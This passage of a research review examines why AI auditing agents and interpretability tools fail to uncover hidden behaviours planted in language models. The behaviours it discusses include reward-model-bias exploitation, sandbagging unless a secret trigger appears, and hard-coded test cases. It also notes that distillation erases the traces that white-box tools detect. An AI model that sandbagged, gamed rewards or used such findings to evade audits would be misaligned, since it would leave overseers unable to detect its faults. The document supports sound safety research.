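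An audit succeeded if the agent's report showed that the target had learned about these biases as a known phenomenon. Finding a few odd habits wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had checked against their own judgement of 22 reports.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits without access to the training data. Agents without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. The higher rate is still low, but ten independent runs at 12% would include at least one success 72% of the time, compared with 26% at 3%.

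In a typical successful audit, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then applied the tool across the reply and found descriptions that linked the habit to "known reward model biases". The tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits agents found. It mainly helped by connecting a habit to its cause, which the tool outputs in CHIVE almost never did.

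The sparse autoencoder didn't help in any condition. Like the natural-language autoencoder, it had been trained only on general data, without the documents about the invented study. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. An agent could have read every feature correctly without finding the objective stated in any of them.

The natural-language autoencoder had an advantage here because its two models started as copies of the target, which had already been trained on the documents about the invented study. This is a fair way to audit a model when the auditor has its weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the autoencoder's training brought out knowledge the target already had. But the result depends on the target having been trained on a description of its own problem, much like AuditBench's synthetic-document models.

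The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the target model. They applied both autoencoders there. Explanations from natural-language autoencoders at a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. AuditBench's tools each read a single layer, so the same problem could have affected them.

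The tool's benefit also depended on which training data the agent could search. It raised the success rate of agents that could search data from all stages of training. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the invented study almost immediately, and the tool didn't help them. The researchers describe it as almost a distraction for these agents.

Compute also limits the tool. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. In long audits, an agent would still have to choose where to use the tool, and could choose badly.

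### Why the two studies disagree

CHIVE and the auditing game both tested natural-language autoencoders, but they gave agents different problems. In the auditing game, the agent had to find what was wrong with the target among nearly unlimited possibilities. A single phrase about reward-model bias could lead it to an idea it would probably never have had otherwise. In CHIVE, the agent received a claim that included the behaviour and a possible cause, so it only had to judge whether the cause affected the behaviour.

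A planted behaviour can also produce an obvious anomaly. If a tool produces a description about errors in reward models when the prompt is a recipe, the agent can see that nothing in the conversation explains it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that successful methods on such targets often look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The natural behaviours in CHIVE, however, were caused by parts of the prompt, such as a parameter name or a default setting, so a tool that mentions these only repeats what the agent can already read.

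The natural-language autoencoder has also helped researchers investigate at least one unplanned behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the tool's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the reply began, which made them suspect faulty training data. They later found training prompts that had been translated into English while the paired replies were still in the original language.

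Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tool contributed to discoveries like this. They described the language switching and three other behaviours from the autoencoder paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without giving the cause, and asked for five explanations. For every behaviour, each model included the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.1's first guess for the language switching was faulty training data in 9 of 10 attempts.

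This weakens the claim that the tool was needed to come up with those explanations. The tool may still be useful, because somebody has to choose between the guesses and the descriptions might help with that. The test covers only four behaviours, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Most importantly, the test starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, whereas an agent in an auditing game often doesn't know what needs explaining.

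An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant behaviours in a target and ask CHIVE's yes-or-no questions about them, then have agents run open-ended searches for natural behaviours in an ordinary model. If the tools helped with both tasks on the planted target and with neither on the ordinary one, the way the behaviour arose would matter most. If they helped only with open-ended searches, the difference would come mainly from the task.

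### How the target's training changes the result

Planted behaviours also differ from one another. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 targets to see how much a tool's success depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. They used two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b-it, and three harmless behaviours. Some targets believed false facts about baking cakes, some preferred Italian food, and some brought up submarines in conversations about the military.

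The researchers planted the behaviours with synthetic documents, example conversations or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They tried each method with and without unrelated data mixed in. To be more realistic, they also repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of the data altered to encourage the behaviour. They call this integrated training because the behaviour arises during the model's normal training instead of in a separate step at the end.

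A behaviour that a target shows more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until targets with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. Most were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. AuditBench doesn't match its targets this way, so some of the difference between its models trained on synthetic documents and those trained on transcripts could come from how strongly they show the behaviour.

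Even after this adjustment, the tools' success varied widely. Targets with integrated training were usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering, but the other training methods had no consistent order of difficulty. A training method that made one behaviour easy to detect could make another difficult, and changing from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the order. Retraining the cake-baking targets with the data shuffled differently made little difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these results.

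Mixing unrelated data into a target's training also had unpredictable effects. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo targets, it made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two, easier in two, and no different in four. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding such data makes the target a harder test.

The largest drop came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's replies. Szablewski and colleagues used the 61 targets, and some models that had only been instructed to show the behaviours, to teach 96 new models. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. With activation oracles, a reader identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained targets, but only 16.3% in students that had learned from them. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned the behaviour through DPO.

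A possible explanation is that the original training data is written in an unusual style, which leaves a mark on the model that the tools can detect. A student trained only on its teacher's ordinary replies can acquire the behaviour without the mark. If this is right, some of the apparent success of white-box tools comes from detecting the training procedure instead of the behaviour.

These results are especially relevant to AuditBench's fixed-prompt tools, because Szablewski and colleagues also applied their oracles to prompts that didn't trigger the behaviour. The 41.1% success rate on directly trained targets shows that these models often leave traces of the behaviour on unrelated prompts, but the rate for students was much lower, so an auditor can't rely on finding such traces. AuditBench's targets are also directly trained, so its results may overestimate how well the same tools would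 work on behaviours that arose in other ways.

These differences come from how much the tool could detect, not from an investigator agent's choices. The model that interpreted the oracle's output didn't decide when to call the tool or what to test next. It had the same role for every target, and the targets showed the behaviours at similar rates. A better interpreter might have recovered more from the outputs for the distilled models, but it would still have had much weaker evidence.

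The main results in this study also relied on comparing each target's activations with those of the model it had been trained from, a comparison often unavailable to auditors. The tools generally did worse without it. Adding this comparison to AuditBench's tools could therefore improve them without changing the agent.

The small models and harmless behaviours limit how far these figures apply to the much larger targets in AuditBench. A larger model might represent a behaviour more clearly, or an oracle built from a larger model might describe it better. Szablewski and colleagues also altered only one stage of OLMo's training. They expect behaviours that arise earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

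## How much of the gap comes from the agent and how much from the tool

A tool leads to a correct finding only if the agent calls it, the output contains evidence, the agent draws the right conclusion, and the agent includes that conclusion in the final report. Treating the overall success rate as the product of the success rates of these steps makes it easier to see how much each kind of failure lowers it.

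### Success as a product of steps

The formula below is a way of organising the results and doesn't come from AuditBench or the other studies. For a single run, let

- *c* be the chance that the agent calls the tool at all,
- *e* be the chance that its calls return usable evidence,
- *h* be the chance that it forms the right hypothesis from that evidence, and
- *k* be the chance that it keeps the hypothesis in its final answer.

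Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of success through the tool is then

*T* = *c* × *e* × *h* × *k*.

If all four are 80%, *T* is 41%, so an agent that does fairly well at every step still fails more than half the time.

The agent can also succeed by chatting with the target. Let *D*₀ be the default agent's success rate, and *D*₁ the rate at which an agent that also has the tool would succeed through chat alone. *D*₁ will usually be lower, because the agent spends some of its effort on the tool. If the two routes succeed independently,

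uplift = *T*(1 − *D*₁) − (*D*₀ − *D*₁).

The first term counts the runs that succeed with the tool but would have failed with chat alone. The second counts the successes that the agent loses by chatting less, or less well. Uplift is negative when the second term is larger than the first.

The Petri results show the effects of both terms. On Defer-To-Users, the summaries raised success from 17 of 64 runs to 41. By the formula, *T* is about 51% if the agents kept all their chat successes and 64% if they lost all of them. On Animal Welfare, success fell from 60 runs to 37, so displacing the search lowered the success rate by at least 36 percentage points.

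The formula doesn't divide neatly between the agent and the tool because some of its parts depend on both. Calling the tool and keeping the hypothesis are up to the agent. The evidence depends on both when the agent writes the tool's inputs, as it does with prefilling. Interpretation also depends on both, because a tool can present good evidence so badly that few readers would understand it.

The losses from the agent and the tool also can't simply be added together. Suppose *c* and *e* are both 50% and the other two steps never fail, so *T* is 25%. An agent that always called the tool would raise *T* by 25 points, and so would a tool that always returned evidence. Both improvements together would raise it by 75 points, to 100%, and there is no natural way to assign the extra 25 points to either. The agent's share of the gap therefore depends on which improvement is counted first.

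### Which steps researchers have measured

Researchers have measured only some of these steps. AuditBench reports that agents called the text-completion tool in about a third of runs, which gives *c* for that tool. Its strong-evidence evaluation comes closest to measuring *e*, but the researchers chose the inputs, and the score is the share of targets that pass a threshold rather than the chance that a run finds evidence.

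For *h* there are examples but no rate. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on a target that hard-codes test cases, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hard-coding. Another target, Increasing Pep, becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and missed the behaviour. In both cases agents had useful evidence and drew the wrong conclusion, though the Petri summaries were much easier to interpret than the list of features.

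AuditBench reports nothing about *k*, but its runs contain the necessary data. The agent writes a file for each candidate behaviour and cuts the list to ten at the end, so researchers could count how often it discards the correct behaviour.

Studies of other kinds of investigation suggest that agents can lose much of what they have found at this late stage. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that reconstruct computer intrusions from security records. On average, 11 models gathered enough evidence to support 44.3% of the recoverable attacker actions, but the evidence they formally cited supported only 25.0%. The loss should be smaller on AuditBench, because the agent only has to name the behaviour and can offer ten guesses.

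*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) scores investigation, reasoning and decisions separately for eight models that browse websites. It identifies investigation as the main bottleneck, with accuracy near 30% on one group of tasks. Decisions were more accurate than reasoning in 22 of 24 combinations of model and subject area, which suggests agents often reached the right answer without a sound argument. The same can happen in AuditBench, where a lucky guess counts as a success. Success rates may therefore overstate how often the agent completed the earlier steps.

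### How much more calling could help

How often agents call the text-completion tool limits how much they can lose by ignoring it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that scaffolded text completion reliably finds some behaviours in synthetic-document models, while agents with the plain version found those same behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Let *s*₁ be the success rate in runs where the agent called the tool and *s*₀ the rate in runs where it didn't. If agents called it in a third of these runs,

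0.15 = ⅓ *s*₁ + ⅔ *s*₀.

Since *s*₀ can't be negative, *s*₁ can't be more than 45%. If every agent called the tool and succeeded at that rate, success would rise from 15% to 45%, a gain of 30 points.

This is still far below the scaffolded result. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on synthetic-document models trained against confession with SFT and 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO, an average of about 85%. Its success rate should be at least that high on the behaviours it reliably finds. The gap between the plain and scaffolded tools on these behaviours is therefore about 70 percentage points or more, and at least 40 of those points must come from something other than runs in which the agent never called the tool.

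The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The call rate was the same on these behaviours as in all runs. Sheshadri and colleagues give the one-third figure for every run that offered the tool, but the 15% figure only for a subset. If agents called it in half of the runs in that subset, the limit on *s*₁ would fall to 30%. If they called it in a quarter, it would rise to 60%.
- No run without a call succeeded. This is the most generous assumption possible. If 10% of those runs succeeded, *s*₁ would be 25% and universal calling would add only 10 points.
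- Agents that ignored the tool would have done as well with it as the agents that chose to call it. They might have done worse if the callers had a good reason to expect a result, or better if the callers turned to the tool because they were already stuck.
- Agents would make as many calls as the current callers do, with inputs of similar quality. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that makes 100 varied calls.

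The figures for all 56 targets suggest an even smaller gain. Agents with the three plain black-box tools succeeded between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the default agent. If the runs that ignored text completion did as well as the default agent, the runs that called it succeeded between 32.5% and 34.0% of the time. On that assumption, calling the tool didn't help on average, though it could still have helped if agents mainly called it on difficult targets.

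Most of the difference must therefore come from the number, variety and presentation of the samples the agent gets when it calls the tool. Improving these could count as fixing either the agent or the tool. The agent was at fault for not requesting similar samples from the plain tool, which could have produced them, but the developers solved the problem by changing the tool.

### Static scores and agents' results

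AuditBench's static tests and agent tests use different material, so comparing their results may not reliably show where evidence gets lost. The table lists the differences and how agents did with each tool.

| Tool | What the static test uses | What the agent gets | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 50 replies to the team's probing questions | Replies to its own questions | 35.5% |
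| Prefilling | 50 replies to openings written to extract confessions | Replies to openings it writes itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| User sampling | 50 invented user messages | One message per call | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion | 50 continuations of "Dear" | One continuation per call | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 50 conversation summaries | The same 50 summaries, plus transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 50 steered replies to the team's questions | Steered and normal replies to its own questions | 22.3% |
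| Prefill steering | 50 steered replies to the team's questions | Steered and normal replies to its own questions | Better than default on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions from one prompt | Descriptions from 50 prompts | Better than default on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features from one prompt | Features from 50 prompts | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | 16 token positions from one prompt | Selected positions from 50 prompts | Little benefit |

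For user sampling and text completion, the static test uses more outputs than most agents see. It always uses 50, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents in the first version of the experiments often called a tool only 5 to 10 times. The difference in sample count alone could therefore produce a high static score and a low agent score. In sample count, the static test is closer to the scaffolded tool, which returns 20 or 100 outputs at once.

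For the sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens, the agent gets output from 50 prompts instead of one, so a low static score doesn't prove that the agent had no evidence. The extra prompts may also make the evidence harder to find. The logit lens passes the strong-evidence test if as few as 2 of its 16 positions are revealing. A reader can easily look through 16 positions, but an agent might have to find similar clues in a report many times longer.

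Petri offers the best match between the static test and the agent, because both use the same 50 summaries. They differ only in that the agent must also decide what to test next. If the single-turn reader identified a behaviour from the summaries and the agent missed it on the same target, the failure would clearly come from the agent, not the tool.

Researchers could make the other comparisons fairer by giving both readers the same outputs. They could also compare each tool's uplift over chat in the static tests with its uplift in full audits. AuditBench's static tests include ordinary chat, so the static uplift is the tool's score minus the chat score. Subtracting the chat score would remove most of the credit a tool gets for revealing flattery or self-promotion, which chat reveals anyway. The published static procedures don't cover the three scaffolded tools, so this comparison would leave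 out the tools with the best results in full audits.

### Losses that an ideal investigator would avoid

An ideal investigator would never do worse with an extra tool, because it could ignore the tool. So when a tool lowers an agent's success rate, the drop is a minimum estimate of how much the agent loses by using the tool badly.

Honesty steering lowered success by 13.2 points, about six times the standard error if the runs were independent. The 4.6-point drop with Petri is about twice its standard error, so it could more plausibly be due to chance, although the drop on Animal Welfare is much too large for chance to explain. The white-box tools' average losses of 3.5 and 3.8 points on KTO targets are weaker evidence, because the default agent had only 224 runs on each kind of target, which gives its success rate a standard error of about 3 points.

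The natural-language autoencoder study gives a clearer example, and its investigator was a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let some agents search only the target's pretraining data and others search its data from every stage of training. The second group could search everything the first could, but it identified the root cause less often. They seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages, so they mostly searched there, but the revealing documents were in the pretraining data. Better judgement about where to look would have avoided this loss without any change to the search tool.

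This argument has limits. Tool outputs take up space in the agent's context (the text it can read at one time), so even a tool whose outputs the agent disregards may hinder it after the first call. A designer who gives agents a tool that makes innocent models confess is also partly responsible for the result. Most importantly, the drop measures only the harm a tool does, not how much an ideal investigator would have gained from it.

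### Human investigators

Another test is to give people the same tools. If they do much better than the agents, the gap probably comes more from the agents than from the tools.

In the game about pleasing reward models, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* succeeded in 13% of runs on the same target, or 42% with pooled runs. If each human team had a 13% chance of success, at least three of the four would succeed less than 1% of the time. With a 42% chance, they would do so about 20% of the time. The teams almost certainly did better than a single run of the agent, but they may have been no better than the pooled system. The teams and the agent also didn't have the same tools and amount of time, so we can't attribute the whole difference to human judgement.

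The game also had no benign models, which makes it easier for a confident investigator. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and the other three were benign. The red team gave two of the benign models odd habits to make them look suspicious, and padded the third, a small model, with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger.

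A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers per task. If a little training greatly improved a model's score, the model might have been hiding its ability. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

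| Model | What it was | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagger and at most 50% to a benign model. It classified one model correctly in phase 1 and two in phase 2. After phase 1, it accused all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar, a sandbagger. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly for the wrong reason, because it was more suspicious of Oak's performance on a general reasoning test, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, than of its performance on the hacking tasks.

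The blue team's mistakes resemble those of AuditBench's agents. Taylor and colleagues report that the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions in phase 1, but the team didn't trust them enough to use them much. The team had good reason to doubt the probes, which also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. These false alarms led the team to give a useful tool too little weight, so both the tool and its users contributed to the error.

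The agent's and the tool's contributions are easier to separate in phase 2. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks or train Yew at all. Later analysis suggested that these tests would probably have exposed Oak and reduced the suspicion of Yew, which would have corrected two of the three remaining errors. The third error, on Baobab, would have been hard to avoid because training also improved this benign model's score on a hard science test. The researchers warn that success after the game isn't strong evidence that the team could have won during it. With only one team and five models, these counts can't be treated as rates.

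These results suggest that the tool-to-agent gap is not due to something peculiar to language models, since skilled people also underused good evidence and ran out of time for important checks. But the task differed from AuditBench's, and the red team was trying to fool its opponents.

### Stronger agents

AuditBench's investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and much stronger ones were available by 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve, which is plausible because a better agent might write its own varied inputs.

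A limited search found no study that gives weaker and stronger investigators the same tools in an auditing game. The natural-language autoencoder study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results aren't directly comparable with those of Anthropic's earlier agent, because they changed the agent's model and the software around it. They also graded the reports differently.

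AI companies do use stronger investigators to audit models before release. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was audited by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Mythos Preview itself, with both serving as investigators and judges. Anthropic found no evidence that the models favoured themselves. But nobody knew the new model's faults in advance, so the audit can't show which investigator found a larger share of them.

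The nearest comparison is CHIVE, where Karvonen and colleagues gave the same tools to predictors from three model families, and none benefited. However, the predictors only judged claims that someone else had written, and a stronger investigator's main advantage might be in deciding what to test.

### The case for each explanation

The case that the gap comes from the agent is strongest for black-box tools. Scaffolding worked on synthetic-document models, which shows that the evidence was available and that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write inputs to elicit it, but the agent failed to do so while running the audit. Agents also did worse when Petri or the larger set of training data gave them more information, which also supports this explanation.

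Someone who blames the tools could reply that a tool that returns one short sample per call is badly designed for searching. If a search engine returned one result at a time, people wouldn't usually blame its user. On this view, tool designers should treat an agent's habits as fixed and plan for them, and the success of scaffolding shows that this is possible.

There is stronger evidence that the tools are at fault on transcript-trained models with KTO. Even the scaffolded tools gave little or no help there, although they avoid most of the mistakes agents make in choosing inputs. The agent could still be partly to blame, because Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reading in all of AuditBench's runs and a better reader might find evidence that it overlooked. Nobody has tested a better reader on AuditBench's hardest targets.

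The target itself is a third possible cause. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen3-14B targets before using them. To pass, a target had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 points more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 passed. If a target rarely shows its behaviour, an agent may have little to find even when it uses a good tool well.

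This may not be a serious problem for AuditBench's main results, which come from Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama targets showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model. That is a lower standard, though, because a target can slightly exceed the original and still show the behaviour only occasionally.

On current evidence, agents probably cause most of the gap for sampling tools on synthetic-document models. The tools are more likely to be the main limit on transcript-trained models with KTO. For activation oracles and sparse autoencoders on the easier targets, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation, because the tools return real clues in a form that is hard to use.

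### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate these explanations by independently varying whether the agent has to call the tool, whether the tool's output is real or ideal, and whether the investigator is weak or strong. A factorial experiment, which tests all eight combinations, can show what each change does alone and how its effect depends on the others.

Researchers would have to use software to force the tool calls instead of asking for them in the prompt. When the UK's AI Security Institute instructed agents to call a tool on every turn, two of the agents did so less than half the time. The software could call the tool at fixed points in the audit and insert the output into the agent's context. If a tool needs an input, the software could require the agent to supply one before continuing.

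An ideal output should contain strong evidence without stating the answer. For user sampling and text completion, researchers could reuse samples that the scaffolded tools had obtained from the same target. For white-box tools, they could select the outputs that AuditBench's classifier marked as strong evidence and mix them with ordinary ones. If a target had no such outputs, they would have to write some. They should report those targets separately, because a clue written by researchers may be clearer than anything a real tool could produce.

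*Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a related design, running AuditBench's investigator on a target with a hidden preference, such as one for owls or Fanta, and then on a version whose preference the researchers have amplified. The instructions and scoring stay the same, so a difference in success should come from the strength of the signal. This changes the target instead of the tool's output, but it also tests whether an agent succeeds when the evidence is clearer.

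The main explanations make different predictions:

| Main problem | Forced calls | Ideal outputs | Stronger investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the tool | Help | Help mainly when calls are forced | Helps if it calls the tool more often |
| The agent misreads the output | Help little | Help the weak agent if the evidence is easier to read | Helps even with real outputs |
| The tool returns too little evidence | Help little | Help once the agent calls the tool | Helps little with real outputs |

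Another group of agents should get a placebo, a tool that returns irrelevant text of about the same length as the real tool's output. The agent can't learn anything from it, so any fall in success would measure how much useful chatting the tool displaces. This would give the *D*₀ − *D*₁ term in the formula, which nobody has measured directly.

The stronger investigator might have read AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours during training, since the list is public and the model is newer. The benchmark's prompts also name the fictional assistant PRISM-4, which could help the investigator recognise the test. If it picked ten of the listed behaviours at random as its final guesses, it would succeed 71% of the time without investigating anything, compared with 58.0% for agents using the best tool. The researchers would therefore need new, unpublished behaviours. They should also confirm that each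 target shows its behaviour, and include benign targets to count false alarms.

Running each of the eight combinations 16 times on each of AuditBench's 56 targets would take 7,168 runs for one tool, compared with 11,648 for all of AuditBench's configurations. If the runs were independent, the difference between any two combinations would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a change of the size that scaffolding produced. A smaller pilot with text completion could test whether the effect of forcing the agent to call the tool approaches the 30-point limit.
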